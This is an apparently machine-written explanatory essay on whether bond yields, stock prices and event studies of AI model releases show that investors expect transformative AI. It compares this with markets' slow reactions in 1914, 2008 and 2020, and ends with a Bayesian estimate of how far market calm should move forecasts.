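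If investors had given a pandemic only a 2 per cent chance, the same fall implies a rise to 44 per cent, and the news had to be much more informative, about 40 times as likely if a pandemic was coming as if it was not. A higher risk premium would lower that ratio, and the news from three countries may have been that informative. But the lower the chance investors had given to a pandemic, the harder it is to explain the first week by evidence alone, and the more plausible it becomes that Italy's lockdown made many of them consider the danger for the first time. Option prices on 19 February are some evidence for this, because they allowed at most a 2 per cent chance of a 30 per cent fall within a month.

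The speed of the fall also weakens some explanations for the calm before it. Taxes on selling and trading costs were the same in mid-February as at the end of the month, and they did not stop investors from selling enough to push the index down 13 per cent in seven trading days. A fund manager's fear of selling too early is a better explanation, because it fades once everybody else is selling. That fear can explain why managers who saw the danger kept their shares, but not why option traders sold insurance against a crash so cheaply.

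For more than two weeks after 24 February, investors marked down the stock market as a whole but left the prices of futures on the next two years' American dividends almost unchanged. Those futures then fell by more than 30 per cent within days. Companies dislike cutting dividends, so a small early fall was reasonable if investors expected a mild slump. But the Italian lockdown had already shown what a Western government might do to stop the virus, and few traders seem to have worked out how similar measures would affect American companies until the United States began to impose them.

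## What asset prices have said about AI, 2023 to December 2026

Transformative AI is AI that would change economic growth or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Economists have worked out how asset prices should behave if investors expected it, and compared this with how prices have behaved since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They use this method because, unlike historians who study prices in 1914 or 2020, they don't yet know what happens next.

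AI can move asset prices even if investors don't expect explosive growth or human extinction. Investors who expect the economy to grow at its usual pace can still buy shares in chip companies because they think AI will make those companies rich, or sell shares in software companies because they think AI will take their customers. Explosive growth or extinction would matter to holders of every long-term asset, including government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI, so most of the research has looked at bonds.

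### Why expecting transformation should raise interest rates

People save less if they expect to be much richer later, or if they doubt that they will live to spend the money. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) concluded that long-term real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth, which the paper defines as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, or human extinction. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates because people would be saving less. Rey had reasoned similarly about the Cuban missile crisis.

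In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + x + g/σ

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, x is the yearly chance of extinction, and ρ measures how much people prefer to have things sooner. The remaining term, σ, measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another, and economists usually put it between 0.2 and 2. Chow and his co-authors include x in ρ, but the formula is easier to follow with the two separated.

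They set ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1. With growth of 1 per cent and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2 per cent, which is close to actual rates in rich countries. With growth of 30 per cent, the rate is 31 per cent. If growth stays at 1 per cent but the chance of extinction is 3 per cent a year, the rate is 5 per cent.

Bond yields would rise much less than this if investors thought transformation was possible but not certain. Suppose they see a 20 per cent chance that growth will jump to 30 per cent for the last ten years of a 30-year bond's life. A promise of $1 in 30 years is worth about 55 cents today if the boom never comes, but only 3 cents if it does. The value is so low in a boom because people will be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them. The probability-weighted average is 44.5 cents, which raises the yield from 2 per cent to 2.7 per cent. A 20 per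 cent chance of extinction within the 30 years has almost the same effect. Even a 50 per cent chance of the boom would raise the yield to only about 4.1 per cent.

Chow and colleagues also found that higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. The bond data start in 1985 at the earliest, so they contain few separate 20-year periods. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship between real rates and growth.

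The theory also has exceptions. Uncertainty about growth makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. With σ at 1, raising the standard deviation of growth to 20 per cent lowers the rate by 2 percentage points, enough to offset a rise in expected growth from 1 to 3 per cent. Growth would not raise interest rates if people cared only about how their spending compared with other people's, or if new products kept an extra dollar as valuable as before. Extinction risk would still raise rates in either case.

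Who gains from AI also affects interest rates. The economist Caleb Maresca has published two models with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's share of the income from AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, while those whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may end up poorer.

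### Real yields in 2026

Chow and colleagues first posted their argument online in January 2023. They described real interest rates over 30 to 50 years as low, and thought this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or that markets were badly underestimating it. Real yields were much higher by the end of 2026. The table shows yields on TIPS, the US government's inflation-protected bonds, which measure real interest rates directly.

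| Date in 2026 | Ten-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 1.94% | 2.63% |
| 27 February | 1.72% | 2.43% |
| 23 July (auction) | 2.44% | |
| 20 August (auction) | | 2.97% |
| 19 November (auction) | 2.90% | |
| 23 November | 2.78% | 3.19% |
| 2 December | 2.91% | |

The January and February figures come from Convextrade's *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* and *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, and the December figure from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Ten-year TIPS sold in November at their highest yield since July 2002, according to the German report *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that August's 30-year yield was the highest since the Treasury resumed selling those bonds in 2010.

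A real yield of 3 per cent is far below 31 per cent. But the 30-year yield rose by about 0.8 percentage points between February and November, roughly what a new one-in-five chance of either extreme within 30 years would produce. That is large enough to be consistent with investors starting to take transformative AI seriously.

Investors also had more ordinary reasons to demand higher yields. Consumer prices rose 3.8 per cent in the year to October, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. By late November traders were almost certain of another increase in December. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in ordinary ten-year yields between late February and late September was in real yields. Higher expected inflation alone therefore cannot explain the rise, but a central bank also raises real yields when it fights inflation.

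Yields on bonds of different maturities help a little to separate these explanations. On 23 November, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), the five-year real yield was 2.58 per cent, not far below the ten-year yield of 2.78 per cent, so investors did not seem to expect anything dramatic to begin between 2031 and 2036. The ten-year yield had risen 1.1 percentage points since 27 February, but the smaller rise in the 30-year yield implies that the average rate for years 11 to 30 had risen only about 0.6 points. This pattern fits a central bank raising rates for a few years better than growing expectations of a transformation in the 2040s.

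Part of the increase may simply be due to technology companies borrowing heavily to build AI data centres, since more bonds for sale can mean higher yields on all bonds. In Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), the investment manager Thomas Urano put the companies' capital spending at $750–850 billion a year and compared it to a federal stimulus package. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) says this effect is strongest when buyers treat AI companies' bonds as close substitutes for government bonds. The extra yield on many of those bonds over government bonds had been rising towards normal levels for corporate debt, so they were becoming weaker substitutes. Companies borrow on this scale because they expect AI to be profitable, but they need not expect it to transform the economy.

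### Bond yields around new AI models

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how yields changed around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took transformative AI seriously and learned something about the future of AI on those dates, long-term yields should have moved.

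Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower 30 trading days after a model's release. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outside experts had tested the models early, so information may have leaked.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether falls of this size could be due to chance in two main ways. First, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same year and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the whole series of yield changes by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The second test doesn't require the timing of releases to be random, but it leaves out the last eight releases.

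Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which suggests faster progress than people had expected, and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values, the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values are adjusted because the study tested bonds of many maturities.

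| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 "faster" | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 "slower" | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the "faster" releases over the shorter period and weak for all 30 releases over the longer one. The result for the "faster" releases stays statistically significant whichever single date is left out, including 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It becomes insignificant when certain pairs or trios of dates are left out.

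The effect of each event is much harder to isolate in this study than in event studies of company takeovers. With 30 releases in 38 months, the average trading day falls within about two of the longer windows, so the estimates depend on a statistical model to divide each day's change among overlapping releases. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge the overlap and chose their method to deal with it.

The pattern, if real, would be odd in an efficient market. If yields tend to fall around the release of each new model, a trader could buy a ten-year bond a few weeks before an expected release and gain about 1 per cent when the yield fell by 0.1 percentage points. Such trades should make the pattern disappear, so either releases repeatedly surprised investors in the same direction, or investors underreacted to news about AI, or some of the pattern is chance.

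The first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025), covered only 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It found a slightly larger average fall, of more than 0.12 points, and suggested that the releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. The 2026 version adds a year of releases, the Metaculus forecasts and the test with shifted yields. It is also more cautious about what the falls mean, concluding only that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

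### What the falling yields might mean

In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors came to expect less growth or thought an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings) less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

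Across 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk, and both totals are hard to believe. The growth total is more than the entire 1 per cent growth rate in the example from Chow and colleagues. The risk total is possible only if investors initially saw at least a 2.9 per cent chance of an extreme outcome each year, or nearly 60 per cent over 30 years. It is also strange that yields fell mainly around releases that made general AI seem closer. Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the totals surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

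Comparing ordinary government bonds with TIPS partly tests the explanation based on extreme outcomes. Extinction or unlimited abundance would make both equally worthless to investors, so a change in the chance of either outcome should affect both prices by the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds rose in price relative to TIPS around the releases, so a change in those chances cannot be the only cause. Lower expected inflation could explain the difference.

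Other explanations are consistent with investors having become more optimistic about growth. In Maresca's second model, yields can fall if investors expect the gains to go to other people. Andrews and Farboodi also cite the economist Ricardo Caballero, who argues that an AI boom pushes interest rates down by enriching wealthy households, which save much of any extra money.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer an explanation based on public finances. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only slightly more. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 points a year slower for a decade, revenue would be $572 billion lower and spending on programmes such as Social Security only $43 billion lower. Faster growth therefore makes it easier for the government to repay its debts without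 inflation, so buyers of its bonds may accept a lower yield.

They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's $32 trillion of debt, which would lower yields by about 0.7 points. They found that the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 points over the 15 days around each of 17 model releases. By their estimate, a release would need to raise expected yearly growth by only about 0.013 points to cause a fall of that size, which is much easier to believe than the changes implied by the simplest model.

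The size of this effect is very uncertain. In their explanatory notes, Kung and colleagues put the fall in yields from the same extra growth at about 1 point instead of 0.7. They also warn that Congress might spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did with the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. And if AI shifted income from wages to profits, tax revenue might respond differently than it has in the past.

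Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this explanation in the price of credit default swaps on US government debt. The price hardly changed around the releases, which counts against the idea that investors had come to fear default less. But a government that borrows in its own currency is more likely to inflate its debts away than to default, and these swaps don't cover losses from inflation. Long-run expected inflation tended to fall, which fits the explanation better.

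*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026), first circulated in December 2025, raised a more basic problem by including more models. It studied 24 closed models, which only their owners can run or modify freely, and 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open ones. Across both kinds, the average change was close to zero.

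Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead many more companies to borrow and invest. But open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of when general AI will arrive shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release. If yields were responding mainly to how capable AI was becoming, they should have moved in the same direction after both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner and those that led them to expect it later, whereas that distinction is central to Andrews and Farboodi's results.

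The rise around open models is the weaker half of Björkegren's finding. It is harder to distinguish from the general trend in some of his tests, and smaller in TIPS. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results change little when they add models from Meta and DeepSeek, two of the main developers of open models. Björkegren's larger sample also includes models from Alibaba and Mistral, and open models from Google and OpenAI, so the disagreement may depend on which releases count as important news.

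### AI profits and damage to particular industries

In theory, faster growth from AI could raise or lower the stock market as a whole, because it would increase both future dividends and the rate at which investors discount them. Suppose dividends always grow as fast as consumption, there is no risk, and ρ is 1 per cent as before. If expected growth rises permanently from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the value of shares doubles when σ is 2, stays the same when σ is 1, and falls by a fifth when σ is 0.5. Economists use values of σ across this whole range. Fear of extinction would lower share prices, so a flat market could reflect hope of faster growth offset by fear of extinction.

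Shares in individual companies can give clearer evidence about expected profits from AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia, whose chips many AI labs use, lost a record $589 billion in market value in one day, and journalists linked the fall to DeepSeek and to doubts about how much companies needed to spend on AI. As with EntreMed's cancer drugs, the basic facts were public before the largest price move, so investors seem to have been slow to work out what R1 might mean for Nvidia, unless they were reacting to later news.

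Most model releases had no such effect. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly did about as well around the releases as on randomly chosen dates. But the extra yield on corporate bonds rose around the 13 "slower" releases. Lenders may have been counting on AI to improve companies' profits, or may have worried about the AI companies that had borrowed the most.

AI shares can command high prices even if investors don't expect AI to transform the economy. In the first version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi pointed out that AI companies could earn large profits by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, which would add little to growth. Investors might also pay more for AI shares as a hedge, because the shares could do well if AI made investors poorer in other ways. But Andrews and Farboodi also cite a 2026 study in which Wachter and Wachter infer from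 technology companies' investment and the industry's forecasts that expected economic growth is high, though very uncertain.

Investors can also drive down a whole industry's share prices because they expect AI to take its customers or force it to charge less. Software shares sold off in February 2026, the month Citrini Research published an essay on AI and the economy that Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) calls "famous but flawed". Bond prices that month don't suggest that investors had also begun to expect explosive growth or extinction. The ten-year real yield fell from 1.94 to 1.72 per cent, whereas either expectation should have raised it. The fall makes more sense if investors wanted safety or feared that lost jobs would reduce spending, though other news could also have lowered yields.

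## What the earlier cases say about market silence on transformative AI

The 30-year real yield in the United States rose from 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022 to 3.2 per cent in November 2026. Inflation and central bank policy can explain much of that rise, and yields should have risen much further if investors expected AI to transform the world within a decade. Market silence is the absence of price changes that a widely expected event should already have caused. Some people treat this silence as a forecast worth respecting. Others think investors are bad at foreseeing anything new, or that nobody could profit from being right.

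### Silence as evidence against short timelines

In their January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated how much the 30-year real interest rate should rise for different chances of transformative AI. They assumed that such AI would have a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30 per cent a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
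|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

If AI had caused the whole 1.6-point rise in yields since 2022, investors would now see a 20 to 45 per cent chance of transformative AI over about twenty years. AI almost certainly did not cause all of it. An even chance within ten years would have required a yield of about 8 per cent, so the market silence mainly concerns forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon.

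An investor who correctly expected transformative AI before the market did could profit by betting against long-term government bonds. Chow and colleagues estimated that a rise of 3 percentage points in long-term rates would cut the value of US government bonds by about $1 trillion. They thought it unlikely that sharp traders "are leaving billions of dollars on the table", so people who expect transformative AI soon should probably move their estimates later.

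This argument does not require most investors to have studied AI. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, who is undecided between buying and selling. A few well-informed people with enough money can move the price until it matches their view.

The economist Tyler Cowen applies similar reasoning to people who predict catastrophe. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he pointed out that anyone who expects no fall in prices before the end is predicting that their arguments will never persuade more investors. He asked what they could know that would fail to persuade others for twenty years. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggested that worriers spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year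 on put options that pay only if share prices fall very far. He argued that most bad scenarios include earlier disasters during which the buyer could cash in, and he suspects that people who won't buy the options don't really believe their own predictions.

Many people who worry about AI reply that they have bet on their beliefs, but by betting on gains rather than losses. According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, one common answer to Cowen is that they bought Nvidia and got rich. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, because they expect AI to become very powerful and see extinction as one possible result. Cowen quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously.

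This answers the charge of insincerity well. It does less to weaken the argument from bond yields, because an investor who expects either a boom or extinction should want to sell long-term bonds.

Whether Cowen's put options are worth buying depends on how much they pay in a crash relative to their cost. Suppose someone worried about AI sees a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a stock market crash. That adds about 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a crash. Crash insurance usually loses money on average, so suppose a dollar spent on puts normally returns 80 cents. If the puts pay eight times their cost in a crash, as Wei Dai's did at their peak in 2020, the added risk raises the expected return to only 88 cents, and the buyer still expects to lose money. If they pay 100 times their cost, the expected return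 rises to $1.80, and the puts are a bargain. Someone with these beliefs can therefore consistently refuse ordinary puts, but has less reason to ignore those with the most extreme payoffs.

A bigger difficulty for Chow and colleagues is that traders may be unable to wait until they are proved right. Halperin concedes that markets are worse at pricing distant events. He notes that betting markets often give absurdly high odds to people who will never win an American presidential election four years away, because correcting the odds would tie up a trader's money for that long. A commenter on the 2023 post said that Jane Street, a large trading firm, doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off.

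A bet on AI can fail before anyone knows whether it was right, as the hedge fund Situational Awareness shows. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects bond traders to recognise AI's importance eventually, according to Halperin, but his best-known bets were on chip and data-centre companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the fund's capital reached $45 billion and that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. In late July 2026 investors began to worry that spending on AI was not producing clear returns, and some memory-chip shares fell 30 per cent. The Free Press puts the fund's loss at roughly $35 billion in two weeks. With that much borrowing, a fall of only 16 to 19 per cent in its holdings' value would have caused a loss of that size. Lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold much of its share portfolio to the investment firm Citadel, according to another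 Fortune (2026) report.

Aschenbrenner could have avoided this by borrowing less, but an investor who borrows less also has less influence on prices. The US government bond market is worth tens of trillions of dollars, so even a $45 billion fund could not have corrected its prices alone.

### Silence as a failure to foresee change

Others accept that markets process familiar news well but doubt that they can price something new. In *Valuing AI*, an essay for the investment firm GMO, Jeremy Grantham (2026) discusses the danger that AI will become far more intelligent than people, then writes that "markets very seldom even try to predict important change". He thinks investors expect present conditions to continue far into the future. For example, American shares cost only 7.5 times their depressed earnings in December 1974, during a deep recession, and 35 times record earnings in March 2000.

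One commenter on the 2023 post wrote of traders that "their heads don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". If no traders have considered how AI might affect interest rates, or if those who have considered it control too little money to move rates, low rates don't reflect a forecast about AI. Another commenter cited the slow response to COVID-19 and argued that a pandemic was a far more familiar idea than a hostile AI.

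Defenders of markets reply that ignoring an important probability is as costly as misjudging it, so traders have a strong motive to look for probabilities that others ignore. They also have an example of a market pricing something without precedent. After the public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461 per cent, while shares in producers of other candidate metals were flat. He correctly concluded that the bomb used lithium, a fact that was then secret. Halperin warns against reading much into this story. The case also concerns higher sales for particular companies, which specialist traders are good at spotting, rather than a change in the whole economy.

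Grantham's own history of bubbles seems to conflict with his claim. He writes that investors paid far too much in advance for great inventions such as railways and the internet, so they must at least have tried to predict important change. They may have been better at imagining large profits than a different kind of economy.

Recent prices fit that distinction. In the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), Duncan Weldon describes how investors first worried that AI would not work well enough, then early in 2026 that it worked too well and would destroy software companies, and later that AI shares were too expensive. All three worries are about profits. Halperin said in his interview that investment banks and consultancies had, on average, hardly changed their ten-year forecasts of economic growth, although some individual forecasters were much more optimistic. So investors are paying close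 attention to AI, but we can infer little from this about how many have seriously considered growth of 30 per cent a year or human extinction.

### Bets that cannot pay in time

A trader who is sure that transformative AI is coming may still have no reason to bet on it. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* calls the most extreme dangers "intrinsically unhedgeable" because nobody would be left to pay the winner. In his part of *Valuing AI*, the financial historian Edward Chancellor makes the same point with a market saying that one should always sell insurance against asteroids. Ferguson gave much the same explanation for markets' calm during the Cuban missile crisis.

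The objection applies to good outcomes too. Suppose a contract pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives, when everybody is either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters. The contract is worthless to its final holder, so a trader who foresees this will not buy it the day before, and nobody will buy it earlier to resell. A bet on rising bond yields is worth making only if yields rise while the winner still has time to enjoy the money, so it is partly a bet on when other people will change their minds.

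*You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* acknowledges that some milder dangers already affect prices. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, had more than doubled in six months and stood at nearly 200 times forecast earnings, helped by fear of AI-enabled hacking. A worried investor could also buy insurance against regional banks defaulting, since they may be easy targets for hackers. But ordinary insurance against AI damage is hard to find, because insurers have too little evidence to price it and several have asked regulators to let them exclude it.

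Chow and colleagues had anticipated the objection and replied that traders would be unable to react only if AI went from harmless to lethal almost overnight and they had not seen it coming. They also pointed out that a believer can gain by borrowing, without waiting for other traders to agree. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average.

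This is sensible advice for someone who expects transformative AI, but it doesn't show that interest rates would respond. A few thousand well-informed people cannot spend enough to change the world's supply of savings. Millions of households would have to save less, and most will do so only when they are convinced themselves. Long-term interest rates may therefore reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed traders.

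The objection is strongest for sudden extinction and much weaker for a boom that builds over ten years, because investors could spend their gains along the way and would still care who owned the profitable companies.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Precedent investors had | First public warning | Repricing | Lag | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | No general war since 1815; three recent crises that ended peacefully | Assassination in Sarajevo, 28 June 1914 | 24–31 July 1914 | About 4 weeks | Government bonds in London |
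| 1918 influenza | A much milder pandemic in 1889–90 | Newspaper reports of the second wave, 14 August 1918 | No clear fall | None measurable | Dow Jones index |
| Second World War | The First World War | German conscription, March 1935 | February to September 1939 | Almost 4 years | Government bonds in Zurich |
| US house prices | Regional falls, but no large national one since the 1930s | Lehman's meltdown scenario, August 2005 | First quarter of 2007 | About 18 months | ABX index of BBB tranches |
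| COVID-19 | SARS and other contained outbreaks; milder pandemics | Pneumonia cases in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | From 24 February 2020 | About 8 weeks | S&P 500 |

Markets took weeks to react in 1914 and 2020. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and Chow and colleagues cite writing on transformative AI from as early as 2008. If ChatGPT was the equivalent of the shots in Sarajevo or the first cases in Wuhan, investors have had more than enough time to think, and the kind of slowness seen in 1914 and 2020 cannot explain the markets' silence.

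But the length of the lag depends on which warning it is measured from. In 1899 Bloch estimated the losses from a great war, and the bond market took 15 years to react. For most of that time investors were right not to panic, because war was not about to begin. ChatGPT may resemble Bloch's book more than it resembles the assassination, because it gave people a general reason to take the danger seriously without showing that the danger was close. If so, prices might stay calm for years and then change within weeks of a more decisive event. The 1914 case also offers one answer to Cowen's question about persuasion. Decades of published arguments about a great war moved the London bond market far less than one week of ultimatums and mobilisations did.

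House prices are the closest parallel, because investors misjudged the risk of a national decline for years. But they were watching the right variable, and the ABX index began to fall within about three months of the first published drop in prices.

Transformative AI has no such variable yet. Investors follow AI companies' revenue, their spending on data centres and new models' benchmark scores, but all of these could rise quickly without the economy growing by 30 per cent a year. If investors misjudged a danger that they could track every month, they could more easily misjudge one that they can't track. Faster economic growth would eventually show up in official statistics, and yields would probably respond within months, but by then yields would tell forecasters little that the statistics hadn't already shown.

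The bets also differ in how long they take to pay off. Wei Dai waited a few weeks and Paulson a year or two, but someone betting on 30-year yields might have to wait decades. A long-lasting error in how markets price AI is therefore more plausible than the lags of 1914 and 2020 alone suggest.

### Alarms that faded

People remember 1914, 2008 and 2020 largely because markets were surprised, so a list of such cases exaggerates how often calm markets are wrong. A fair count also includes threats that did less damage than feared, such as SARS and the 2009 H1N1 swine flu. The 2014 Ebola epidemic devastated parts of West Africa but did not become a pandemic. In the late 1990s people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, but few serious failures followed. Investors who stayed fairly calm through these alarms did well.

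False alarms can look much like real ones beforehand. A commenter on the 2023 post said that in mid-January 2020, only one participant in a forecasting tournament for the rationalist community, many of whose members read LessWrong, thought COVID-19 was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

Choosing famous cases also leaves out disasters that investors foresaw. If investors lower prices gradually over several years, there is no spectacular crash, and historians have less reason to write about the market. Chadefaux avoided part of this problem by studying all the wars in his data, not just the famous surprises, and still found that investors tended to underestimate the risk. In Brussels before 1914, by contrast, share prices fell in anticipation of wars that did not happen.

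To judge how much evidence market silence on transformative AI provides, a forecaster needs to know how often markets are silent before a disaster and how often they are silent when none is coming. The famous surprises can help estimate the first rate, but only the alarms that came to nothing can show the second.

### How far silence should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, before looking at any prices. If it is not coming, markets will be silent with probability 0.95, which allows for the occasional false alarm. If it is coming, they will be silent with probability s. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

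chance after silence = 0.30 × s / (0.30 × s + 0.70 × 0.95)

| Probability of silence if transformative AI is coming (s) | Chance of transformative AI after silence |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 30% |

Someone who thinks markets predict well will choose a low s and conclude that transformative AI is unlikely, while someone who expects market silence whether or not it is coming will keep the same forecast.

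The historical cases can help us choose s, though there are very few. Influenza is best left out, because investors may have priced it correctly. That leaves four disasters. Markets were calm a month before those of 1914 and 2020, but not before that of 1939. The 2008 case depends on when the disaster began. If it began with the banking collapse that September, markets were not calm a month before, so they were calm in two cases out of four, and Laplace's rule of succession gives (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.5. If it began when house prices started to fall in 2006, they were calm in three out of four, and the rule gives 0.67.

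The studies of the four cases found no clear sign in prices five years ahead. Since prices were silent in all four, the estimate of s at that distance is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.83. So s depends heavily on how far away transformative AI is. Market silence is fairly good evidence that investors expect nothing dramatic in the next few months, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s or 2040s.

These values are probably somewhat too high, since the famous cases over-represent surprises. Investors also have far more money at stake in AI than they had in the virus in January 2020, so they have more reason to think about where it is heading. But bets on AI take longer to pay off. A value of about 0.7 seems reasonable for a twenty-year forecast, and would lower the chance from 30 to 24 per cent. The fall should be smaller if AI caused some of the rise in yields since 2022, because markets would then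 have reacted to some extent.

Market silence also affects the probabilities of the two kinds of transformation differently. Suppose the original 30 per cent consists of a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that markets would be silent with probability 0.5 before a boom but 0.95 before extinction, because no bet on extinction would pay. After silence, the chance of explosive growth falls from 20 to about 12 per cent, while the chance of extinction rises slightly, from 10 to 11 per cent. A forecaster who accepts the payoff objection should therefore treat calm markets as a reason to lower their estimate of explosive growth, but not their estimate of extinction.
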